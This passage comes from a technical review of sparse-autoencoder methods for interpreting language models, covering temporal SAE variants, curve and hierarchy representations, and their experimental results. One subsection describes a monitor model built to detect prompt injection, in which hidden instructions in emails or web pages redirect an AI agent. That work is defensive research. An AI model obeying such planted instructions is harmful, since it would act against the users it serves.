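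No direction represents "the second token is B". The amount of b is about 1.1 if both tokens are B, 1 if only the first is, 0.1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. No threshold on this amount separates the cases where the second token is B from the cases where it isn't, and adding in the amounts of a and c doesn't help.

Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by editing the stored vector and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They based one kind of edit on the assumption that each position has its own linear subspace (a flat region made up of several directions), and another on the assumption that each pair of adjacent tokens has one. For the onion edit, they added the difference between the new token's vector and the old token's, scaled for the position.

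| Size of network | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each adjacent pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

For the two smallest networks, this result comes much closer to ruling out single directions than the experiments on circles do, because the linear edits failed almost completely and the test covers everything these networks do. The search method probably did not cause the failure, since it found linear subspaces in networks of the same size that did not receive their own output as input and so could not peel off layers.

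The bottom rows show why failed edits are more informative than successful ones. The onion edit also worked on the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position. An edit designed for one format can therefore succeed on a model that uses another, so the success of an edit designed for circles doesn't prove that the model uses circles.

The onion is a sum of scaled vectors, so it resembles the additive formula. But a vector's scale indicates where a token occurred, not how strongly a concept is present. This breaks the linear behavior that Olah considers essential, which a circle of weekdays need not do. The onion is therefore a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis for neural networks in general. Its relevance to language models is much less certain. Onions suit a list that the network reads back in order, and the larger networks had room for linear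 subspaces and used them. Csordás and colleagues did not look for onions in transformers, but they point out that language models also have to fit many features into comparatively few dimensions, which might favor similar solutions.

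## Comparisons of extraction methods that model dependence over time

An ordinary SAE encodes each activation separately, without using the rest of the text. Since 2025 several groups have built methods that take account of neighboring positions. These methods drop the assumption that positions are independent, but they still describe an activation as a sum of learned directions, so they keep the assumption that features are one-dimensional. They have little room to improve reconstruction, because the current activation already contains whatever the model has carried forward. They could improve how the features divide up that information, for example by giving a topic one steady feature instead of many features that fire on single words.

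### Splitting an activation into old and new

Lubana and colleagues call their method Temporal Feature Analysis. It divides each activation into a predicted part, which earlier activations can account for, and a novel part. Both parts use the same directions, which form the columns of a matrix D:

x̂ₜ = D pₜ + D nₜ

The method computes the predicted code p and the novel code n in four steps:

1. Take the dot product of each activation up to position t with every direction and apply a ReLU. This gives a rough code for each position.
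2. Use an attention layer to compare the current rough code with the earlier ones, and mix the earlier ones according to how well they match.
3. Scale the mixture to fit the current activation as closely as possible. The result is pₜ.
4. Subtract D pₜ from the activation and encode the remainder with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK SAE. The result is nₜ.

Training minimizes the squared error of the whole reconstruction but limits the number of active features only in the novel code. The independence prior therefore applies only to what is new at each position.

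"Predicted" is a slightly misleading name, because the current activation helps determine which earlier positions count, and a real forecast couldn't use it. If a story returns to a character from 200 tokens ago, for example, the attention layer can pick out the earlier passage because the current activation already contains information about that character.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs. On simple stories its normalized error was 0.139, compared with 0.152 for a BatchTopK SAE. Both scored 0.139 on web text, and the SAE had a slightly lower error on code (0.149, compared with 0.152 for the method). The predicted part made up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained about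 65 percent. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to slow signals, which contribute a lot to an activation's length but vary little. However, a predicted part that mostly reproduced the average activation would also account for much of the length and little of the variance, because variance is measured relative to the average.

To check what each code captures, the researchers used a Fourier transform to split the activations in a story into a slow half, which changes gradually, and a fast half, which changes rapidly. They then computed a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

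| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The SAE codes somewhat resemble both halves. This suggests that SAEs keep the slow information but mix it with the fast, and that the new method's contribution is to separate the two.

### Stories, ambiguous sentences and a hidden grid

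Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and mark where each event began. The predicted codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event. Novel codes and SAE codes generally had low similarity. When they grouped a story's tokens by their predicted codes, the groups were runs of consecutive tokens that roughly matched the events. The SAE codes grouped tokens by word, for instance putting the occurrences of "and" together.

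They also tested 50 garden-path sentences, which readers misread at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb meaning "crew", and its subject is "the old". Each sentence had an unambiguous partner, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers reasoned that a model has to keep both readings open until it reaches the object, so the subject and verb should be about equally similar in both versions. Only the predicted codes showed this pattern. In some examples, the predicted codes also linked "man" to the words that make it a verb, while the SAE codes matched the misleading reading.

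Passing this test does not establish that the predicted code tracks sentence structure. A code that barely responded to individual words would also give the same similarities in both versions, since they differ by only one word.

A third test used a structure that the model could not have learned in training. The researchers assigned nine ordinary words to the points of a three-by-three grid and recorded the word at each step of a 500-token random walk on it. After enough steps, a language model starts to predict the current word's neighbors on the grid, and the grid appears in the principal components of its activations. The grid also appeared clearly in the predicted codes, but only partly in the novel and SAE codes.

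Lubana and colleagues also intervened here, replacing the last token's position on the grid with that of another word and checking whether the model now predicted the other word's neighbors. Edits based on the predicted code worked for four of the nine words, while those based on SAE codes worked for essentially none. Two of the four words also responded to edits of the novel code, so even here the method did not fully separate the two parts.

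The last test used the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations. The researchers plotted the codes in two dimensions, keeping similar points close together. Only the predicted codes both separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly from early tokens to late ones. On a measure of how much a path twists, a sample conversation scored about 2 with the predicted codes and 25 to 30 with the others. The activations came from a chat version of Gemma-2-2B, although the researchers had trained all the methods on the original version.

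### Would any average look smooth?

An attention layer outputs a weighted average of earlier positions, and averages change slowly whatever they contain. If the activations in a text were independent random vectors with mean zero, the average of the first 50 would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the average of the first 51, and about 0.85 with the average of the first 70. (For the first m and first n vectors, with m smaller, it is about √(m/n).) Smooth paths and a high similarity to slow signals are therefore weak evidence about the language model, because the method would produce them to some degree from noise.

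The story scores have the same problem. Two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two from different events, so any smooth code will score higher within events than across them. A fairer comparison would use pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within an event and some across a boundary.

An average over everything so far would change gradually across a boundary. To produce blocks with clear edges, the attention weights have to change when the event does, which is possible only if the activations contain information about the event. Separating user from assistant also requires more than smoothness. The grid is the best evidence that the predicted code captures something in the model, because editing it changed the model's predictions in the expected way for some words.

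In one variation, Lubana and colleagues trained the attention layer without the SAE for the novel part. Events were still visible in the codes, but the paths were more tangled and the groups less clear. The attention layer can therefore find some of this structure without the SAE, and training the two together sharpens it. A more informative test would be to train the full method on a language model with random weights, or on sentences from unrelated documents, and see how much of the smoothness remained.

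The method has other limits. The predicted code is dense and uses about 2,000 directions. Their strengths vary together so much that they amount to only 20 to 30 independent directions, compared with about 400 for the novel code. This is compact mathematically, but a person can't inspect 2,000 strengths one at a time, and Lubana and colleagues show readable labels only for novel features. Training can also fail, because either part can account for the same activation and the novel part sometimes dominates. This happened often on Llama-3.1-8B until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At a layer about 80 percent of the way through that model, the predicted part no longer dominated. The researchers suggest that late layers drop context that isn't needed for the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

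Luo and colleagues retrained the method to compare it with their own and got much worse results. With 16,384 features and half a billion training tokens, it explained 62 percent of the variance on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 73 percent for a BatchTopK SAE. The attention layer alone had about 1.07 billion parameters, while the whole SAE had about 76 million. Such a large layer may need more training than it got, since Lubana and colleagues used twice as many tokens and found no gap. They also report that a much narrower attention layer reconstructs about equally well, so the layer probably doesn't need to be so large.

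### Features that agree between neighboring tokens

The meaning of a text usually changes slowly, while its grammar changes from word to word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) uses this difference to sort an SAE's features. It reserves 20 percent of the features for high-level information and the rest for details. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level features must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

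What is new is a contrastive loss on the high-level features. Take a batch of N pairs of neighboring tokens. Let zᵢ and z′ᵢ be the high-level codes of the two tokens in pair i, and let s be cosine similarity. The loss for that pair is

−log [ exp s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ) ]

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged. The loss falls when a token's code resembles its neighbor's code more than it resembles codes from the rest of the batch. The sum in the denominator stops the SAE from cheating. If the high-level features had the same strengths everywhere, every similarity would be 1 and each of the two terms would be log N, which is no better than guessing the partner at random.

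After training, a Temporal SAE still processes one activation at a time, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary SAE. Because it has no memory of earlier activations, a high-level feature can detect the topic at the word "the" only if the activation at that word already contains information about the topic.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the codes on exam questions in many subjects, using Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained probes to identify the subject of the question a token came from (meaning), the particular question (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on meaning and context, and about as well on syntax. Most of the information about meaning and context was in the high-level features, while the low-level features alone were enough to identify parts of speech. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE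 explained 75 percent of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 76 percent.

The context test is close to the training objective. Neighboring tokens nearly always come from the same question, so training a token's code to match its neighbor's and differ from those of other texts is almost the same as training it to identify the text. The result for subjects is more impressive, because the loss does not reward similar codes for different questions on the same subject, such as history.

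Pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbor raised probe accuracy by 0.11 on context and lowered it by 0.10 on syntax. Expanding the high-level group to half of all features had a similar effect. A simpler loss that only penalized differences between neighbors, without comparing them to other texts, lowered accuracy by 0.07 on meaning and 0.10 on context. The boundary between high-level and low-level features is therefore partly chosen by the researcher rather than discovered by the method.

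Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest jump in each feature's strength between neighboring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma, the high-level features scored 0.10 and the low-level ones 0.15, but the SAE as a whole scored 0.13, the same as BatchTopK. The loss had concentrated smoothness in one group of features without increasing it overall. On Pythia, the high-level features scored 0.09 and the low-level ones 0.17. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, they found the same order on Gemma but the reverse on Pythia, with 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones. The separation may therefore depend on details of training.

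Bhalla and colleagues also tried two practical uses of the Temporal SAE. They used it to compare the responses that human raters had chosen and rejected in a dataset for training harmless assistants. The two sets differed in features for crime and violence, but also in features for formal language and quotations. These differences led the researchers to a flaw in the data. Raters had often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one. In a steering test with 30 features, high-level features gave a better trade-off between introducing the concept and keeping the text coherent. Steering with ordinary SAE features often made the model repeat particular words.

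### A memory for each feature

In a Persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues give every feature its own memory. An encoder first produces an ordinary sparse strength aₜ for the feature at position t. The method then mixes it with the feature's previous state:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states h instead of the strengths a. Training sets a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature, so the researchers don't have to choose in advance which features are slow. If λ is 0, the feature's state doesn't depend on earlier states, as in an ordinary SAE. When a feature stops firing, its state halves about every 7 tokens if λ is 0.9 and about every 69 tokens if λ is 0.99.

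A long memory also makes the code slower to respond when the text changes. Suppose a text switches from tennis to cooking, and each topic has a feature with λ = 0.99 that fires at strength 1 throughout its passage. Sixty-nine tokens after the switch, both states are about 0.5, so the code still represents tennis as strongly as cooking.

After training, most features had short memories. On Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, and 95 percent of features had a λ below about 0.45, which means they lost more than half their state by the next token. The result did not depend much on the starting values or on the length of the training sequences. Features decayed somewhat more slowly in larger models, with a median λ of 0.34 for Pythia-12B.

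On Gemma-2-2B, the Persistent SAE and BatchTopK each explained 73 percent of the variance. But the Persistent SAE had an advantage because its states retain earlier activity, which gives its decoder about 560 nonzero values at each position, compared with about 20 for BatchTopK. When Luo and colleagues limited each decoder to the 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE explained 68.9 percent and BatchTopK 71.7 percent. Most of the extra values are therefore small remnants of earlier activity that contribute little, and the memory doesn't improve reconstruction. This fits the tiny gains that the same researchers found when they used earlier feature strengths to correct an ordinary SAE.

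"Slow" features are the 1 percent with the highest λ, and "fast" features are the 50 percent with the lowest. Fast features fired relatively often on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. A language model wrote descriptions of the features and then used them to predict where each feature fires. On Gemma, it scored 0.89 for fast features and 0.79 for slow ones, compared with 0.87 for BatchTopK features. The slow features still had recognizable subjects, such as cosmology or ethnic conflict. Their lower score may partly reflect the test, which measures how well the descriptions predict when a feature fires, not how well they capture what its accumulated state represents.

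The states of slow features are very smooth, but the formula guarantees much of this by multiplying every new strength by 1 − λ. Before this averaging, the strengths of Gemma's slow features were less smooth than those of an ordinary SAE (0.26 compared with 0.14, where a higher score means less smooth).

To test whether slow features track the subject of a text, Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions in different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject at each token. They compared the Persistent SAE with running averages of an ordinary SAE's codes, which use the same formula without changing the encoder. The table gives results for Gemma. A subject score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes limited to 1 percent of the features used the slowest features if the method learns a λ for each feature, and random features otherwise.

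| Codes | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of features | Subject score, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with a fitted λ for each feature | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Luo and colleagues emphasize the column for 1 percent of features, where the Persistent SAE is far ahead. It concentrates information about the subject in 164 features without using subject labels. This requires joint training, since fitting a λ to the features of a finished SAE had almost no effect. But a simple running average of an ordinary SAE's codes gives the best result in the table if the only aim is to identify the subject. Those codes already contained the information, spread over many features and positions.

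The equation lets each feature carry forward only its own activity, but features don't persist independently of one another. For each feature, Luo and colleagues found the eight others that most often fired near it. These partners were more active when a new document continued the same subject than when the subject changed, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The feature itself showed a smaller difference. The subject therefore seems to persist more as a group of related features than as any single one. Adding links between such partners to an ordinary SAE's reconstruction helped only slightly more than linking unrelated features whose directions overlapped equally.

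### Monitoring for hidden instructions

Persistent features could be useful for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B as a monitor to read records of Llama-3.3-70B working as an agent on banking, travel and office tasks. Only some of the records contained an injection. They used only attacks that had failed, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing a suspicious bank transfer.

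A probe trained on the activation at the end of the untrusted text was also applied up to 350 tokens later. At the end of the text, fast features and ordinary SAE features detected the injection best. At later tokens, their accuracy fell toward chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

The memory in the equation probably explains little of this result at long distances. The highest λ among the slow Gemma features the researchers list as examples is 0.918, and a state with that λ falls to about 1 percent of its value in 50 tokens. To keep a tenth of a state for 350 tokens, λ has to be above 0.993. Unless the probe relied on a few features that slow, the signal must have lasted because later activations made the same features fire again. Luo and colleagues suggest that both processes contribute. If repeated firing explains most of the result, then either the language model carries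 the information forward or later text supplies it again, and the Persistent SAE contributes by representing that information with the same features each time.

The design also favors stable codes. A fixed probe can fail at 350 tokens because the information is gone or because other features now represent it. Retraining the probe at each distance would distinguish these cases. Failed attacks can also leave traces, such as the agent mentioning that it will ignore the instructions. A running average of ordinary SAE codes identified subjects well, so it would be a useful comparison here.

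The researchers then turned each probe into a direction and pushed the monitor's activation along it just before the monitor answered whether an injection had occurred. The direction from slow features moved the answer the most, and in the expected way at every distance. Directions from the ordinary SAEs had small or reversed effects. The experiment did not intervene on the agent, so it is evidence only about the monitor's judgment.

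### Encoding whole passages

Another approach is to give an SAE the average activation over a passage instead of the activation at each token. Averaging mostly cancels details specific to single words and keeps what the words have in common. This approach still assumes independence, but between passages rather than tokens. It also discards word order, since shuffling the activations within a passage leaves their average unchanged.

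*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* applies this idea to conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using one average per user or assistant turn. In one example, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's features covered digits and arithmetic but not the error.

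The researchers tested this more systematically with 2,000 turns. A language model compared lists of feature descriptions with a detailed summary of each turn and judged which list was more complete. It chose the turn-averaged features in 87.9 percent of the comparisons that included them. But it could pick the right turn out of ten from their descriptions only 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for descriptions of an ordinary SAE's most strongly active features. Turn-averaged features therefore describe a turn's general character better but its distinctive details worse. Part of the first result may come from how the descriptions were written. The researchers gave the model that wrote them whole turns for the turn-averaged features but individually marked tokens for the ordinary ones, which would encourage broader descriptions of the turn-averaged features.

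On single tokens, a turn-averaged SAE had a normalized error of 1.80, worse than the 1 it would score by outputting nothing. A nested version largely avoids this problem by training half the features to reconstruct the turn's average and all of them to reconstruct each token. Its error was 0.116 on averages, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE, and 0.167 on tokens, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE. However, the nested version did worse in most of the judged comparisons.

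The main practical benefit of turn-averaged SAEs is smaller attribution graphs, which researchers use to trace how features in earlier layers affect later ones. These graphs grow with the number of tokens when built with an ordinary SAE. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 128,000 possible nodes with an ordinary SAE and about 5,000 with a turn-averaged one. The smaller graphs are somewhat less accurate. When the researchers added a feature's direction to the activations, the resulting changes matched the graph's predictions less closely for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones, although the predicted and actual changes nearly always had the same sign.

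In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of averaging from that of the training target. They divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each chunk separately. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's own average activation. Their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average activation of the neighboring chunk, so only information that the two chunks share is useful. A third version combines both targets.

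In a random sample of 1,000 features from each SAE, 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk features and 17.2 percent of BatchTopK features responded to a consistent idea that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. The researchers also looked for features that detect steps in reasoning, such as backtracking. When they rewrote backtracking passages to remove cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66 percent of them, while the best BatchTopK and Temporal SAE features detected fewer than 5 percent. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE did best across the reasoning types. A benchmark that used only those passages would therefore have ranked it first, even though its backtracking feature depended heavily on particular words.

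Cross-Chunk was best at finding the other chunk from the same document when the two shared few words. It ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk was trained on nearly the same task, so this lead is unsurprising. It also led in a less closely related test, classifying scientific papers from later years by field, with 82.9 percent accuracy.

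### Which comparisons are fair

The methods make different assumptions about time, and each has its own cost.

| Method | Assumption about time | Input to the code | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | What the past can't account for is independent at each position | Current and all earlier activations | Dense predicted code and an attention layer to train |
| Temporal SAE | A fixed share of features stays similar between neighbors | Current activation | The researcher chooses the share and the pairs |
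| Persistent SAE | Each feature fades at its own constant rate | Current activation and the feature's own past | Hundreds of nonzero values at each position |
| Turn-averaged and Mean-Chunk SAEs | Important concepts survive averaging | Average over a passage | No order or detail within the passage |
| Cross-Chunk SAE | Important concepts carry over to the next passage | Average over a passage | Loses what is specific to one passage |

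Reconstruction scores are hard to compare across these rows. A budget of 128 features per token is much larger than 128 per 512-token chunk, but the chunk's average also contains less to reconstruct. Within a row, a low error can come from reading more numbers, as with the Persistent SAE's states and the predicted code. The comparison between Temporal and Matryoshka SAEs is the clearest, because both have the same number of features, budget and 20/80 split. They differ mainly in the contrastive loss, which probably explains the gains on meaning and context.

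For tests of topics and events, the most useful baseline is an average of an ordinary SAE's codes. It takes almost no extra compute, and in Luo and colleagues' table it beat the method designed for the purpose when the probe could use every feature. The passage-level studies include similar baselines that pool ordinary codes over a passage, and the new methods still did better on several tests. Averaging before encoding thus seems to have some advantage over averaging afterward, perhaps because a signal too weak to reach an SAE's threshold at any token can still stand out in the average.

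Few of the experiments show that a language model itself treats slow information as a separate component. Most measure what a person or a probe can read from the codes. The grid edits test more than that, but they succeeded for fewer than half of the words. In the injection study, the researchers changed the monitor's activation only at the last token of the question. The result shows that the direction from slow features affects the answer at that point, but not whether the monitor had carried the signal along that direction through the 350 tokens in between.

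## Comparisons of extraction methods that model groups, hierarchies and curves

The methods that model time still give every feature a single direction. Other methods use larger units, such as a tree of features, a group of directions or a region of activation space. How much these methods can improve on an ordinary SAE depends on how that SAE handles a concept that needs several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

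### How an ordinary SAE divides up a curve

If an SAE reconstructs every point of a curve accurately, its features together must preserve the curve's shape. But the features can share this work in different ways, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* names as follows:

- Capture: a few features span the flat region that contains the curve, and the same few are active at every point.
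- Tiling: each feature covers only a stretch of the curve.
- Shattering: a form of tiling in which the stretches barely overlap, so the features take turns.
- Dilution: a form of tiling in which the stretches overlap heavily and the curve uses far more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose the curve lies in a flat region of k dimensions. An SAE captures it with precision ε if the same k or fewer features are enough to reconstruct every point on the curve to within ε.

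The paper proves that three conditions guarantee capture: some k of the SAE's directions exactly span the flat region, no two directions in the whole dictionary overlap by as much as 1/(2k − 1), and the SAE's reconstruction error on the curve is at most some small λ. The precision is then proportional to λ. However, the proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealized one that searches for the best features step by step, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained SAE will use the right features even if it has them.

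The overlap condition is also strict. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. The proof allows negative strengths, which ordinary SAEs don't have. Without them, a circle around the origin needs at least three directions, and some pair of these will overlap by at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit. A constant offset could avoid this, but then the features would have to be active whenever the weekday is absent. The theorem is therefore best read as describing when capture is possible in principle.

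To see what training produces, the researchers generated data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and straight segments, each in its own randomly oriented flat region of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points on four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active per data point, then tested how well k features could reconstruct each k-dimensional shape. The results were best with about 4 active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with more, many of the features active at each point were redundant.

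Even the best-scoring budget, 4 active features, is too small to capture the shapes fully. The shapes take up 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them need about ten or eleven active features, and a budget of 4 allows only one per shape. The score probably peaks at 4 because it counts only k features for each shape, and larger budgets spread a shape over more than k.

The researchers then studied nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The date is" followed by a year. They trained SAEs of five designs with 32,768 or 65,536 features. None captured the curves compactly. Reconstruction of a curve kept improving as the researchers added features well beyond the curve's number of dimensions, a pattern they call dilution. On the curve of years, some features tracked the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others tracked the decade.

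Individual features also matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs' codes for the points on any one curve had very similar geometry. Two SAEs may tile the same curve in different places, which could explain why some features change with the random seed. The similarity in geometry is partly unavoidable, though, because two accurate reconstructions of the same points must have nearly the same shape.

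To test whether Llama uses the curves, the researchers averaged the activations for each value of a concept and moved a prompt's activation in a straight line from one value's average to the next. Between the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. This shows that the part of the activation they moved encodes the day of the week. The smooth change is weak evidence for a curve, because a network's output changes smoothly along any straight line between two activations, even if each day has a separate direction.

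### Whether curves could use up a large SAE

An SAE can always tile a curve more finely, so a few common curves might take up most of its features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyze this as a problem of allocation. If concept i is present at a share pᵢ of positions and the SAE devotes nᵢ features to it, the total loss is

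Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where the nᵢ add up to the size of the SAE, N. A concept with one direction needs one feature, and further features do nothing for it. If all concepts are like this, an SAE of size N finds the N most common ones. For a curve, however, each extra feature may lower the loss a little more, and this can be worth more than representing a rare concept at all.

Suppose the frequency of concepts falls with their rank i as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each concept falls as n^−β, where n is the number of SAE features used for that concept. The number of concepts found then grows in proportion to the SAE's total number of features, N, if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times larger finds only five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a curve, an SAE with 100 million features found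 3 million concepts.

Nobody knows the true values of α and β. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on spheres of various dimensions. When all points were the same distance from the center, the loss on spheres in six to eight dimensions fell very slowly as features were added, with β at about 0.05, and was still falling at 10,000 features. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each sign. They consider this the best reason to think that real SAEs avoid the problem, since concepts in a language model usually vary in intensity.

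This reassuring result may not extend to TopK SAEs. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, whose features are active on one side of a flat boundary. Such a boundary can cut a short arc from a circle of fixed size but can't isolate a narrow range of angles when the points lie at many distances from the center. A TopK feature can isolate such a range because whether it is active depends mainly on the activation's direction.

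To estimate α, they looked at how often features fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The frequencies fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and they inferred that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these figures would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. The estimate is rough in any case, because the frequencies of SAE features may differ from those of concepts.

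If thousands of SAE features tiled one curve in a few dimensions, many of them would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few features this close together in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features whose nearest neighbor had a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined closely, those neighbors never fired. SAEs on language models do tile curves, but there is no sign yet that most of their features are used this way.

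### Hierarchies of features

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, addresses the absorption of general features by specific ones. It keeps the ordinary encoder and decoder but changes the loss to

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only, and the sum runs over a few sizes chosen in advance. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536.

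This discourages absorption because absorption increases the error of the reconstruction from the first m features. For example, suppose "pet" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and only the pet feature is among the first m. If the dog feature absorbs the pet direction, the full reconstruction stays perfect, but none of the first m features is active on a dog, so their squared error on it rises from 1 to 2.

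Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 40 features active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had a first-letter absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It typically needed one feature to detect a first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. It was also better at removing one concept without affecting others, and its features were about as easy to describe. However, it explained slightly less of the variance (70 percent instead of 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train. As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

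The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may depend on the model and the budget. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 with 24,576 features and a budget of 120. BatchTopK had the least first-letter absorption by their stricter measure. Matryoshka SAEs also have the drawback mentioned earlier, that their small groups of features mix concepts that occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the loss makes the same useful features reappear in every training run.

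Matching-pursuit SAEs, which Valérie Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the encoder instead. The encoder finds the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what is left. In the earlier example, "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8). If the activation contains only "cat", its dot product with the "happy" direction gives a false reading of 0.6. Matching pursuit subtracts "cat" first, so nothing is left and "happy" reads 0.

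This method doesn't always recover the correct strengths. If "cat" has strength 1 and "happy" has strength 0.5, the activation is (1.3, 0.4). The method gives "cat" a strength of 1.3 and then "happy" only 0.32, because each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction just used. It therefore suits hierarchies like the one Park and colleagues described, in which the part that distinguishes a mammal from other animals is perpendicular to the animal vector. The search also takes one step per active feature, whereas an ordinary encoder computes all the strengths at once.

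Mark Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the network in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025). A small SAE detects general concepts, and each of its features has its own low-level SAE, which runs only when that feature is active. If "corgi" belongs to the low-level SAE for "dog", it can't be active unless "dog" is, which rules out the usual form of absorption. This design also saves computation, since most low-level SAEs don't run at any one position. But a strict tree gives each concept only one parent. "Guide dog" belongs under both "dog" and "disability", so the network would have to learn it twice or leave out one connection.

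Deciding which features are parent and child is a problem in itself. A feature that is active almost everywhere covers every occurrence of "dog" without having anything to do with dogs. *Tree SAE* (2026) therefore adds a condition on directions, with the score

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where d* is the true direction of the child concept. Both features have to point partly toward it. In the pet example, d* lies halfway between the two perpendicular directions, so the score is 0.71. An unrelated feature perpendicular to both scores zero. If the dog feature absorbs the pet direction, the score is still 0.71, so the condition can't detect absorption by itself. One also has to check that the parent is active whenever the child is.

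### Groups of directions

Hierarchical methods still describe each branch with single directions. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that this makes splitting unavoidable for a concept that fills d dimensions if fewer than d features can be active for it. If k features can be active, the points lie at distance t from the origin and the error may not exceed ε, they prove that the SAE needs at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

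directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. With one active feature, halving the error doubles this minimum in two dimensions and multiplies it by 32 in six.

A larger budget removes this problem, but the L1 penalty creates another. Even if d directions can reconstruct the concept exactly, adding another direction in the same flat region lowers the best achievable loss, for the same reason that a merged feature for French texts about Paris incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two separate features. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for the L1 penalty with ideal codes, and they say their proof doesn't establish the same for TopK.

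Their alternative, the subspace-aware SAE or SASA, treats a group of r directions as one feature. It works in three steps:

1. For each of K groups, the encoder computes r numbers, which may be negative.
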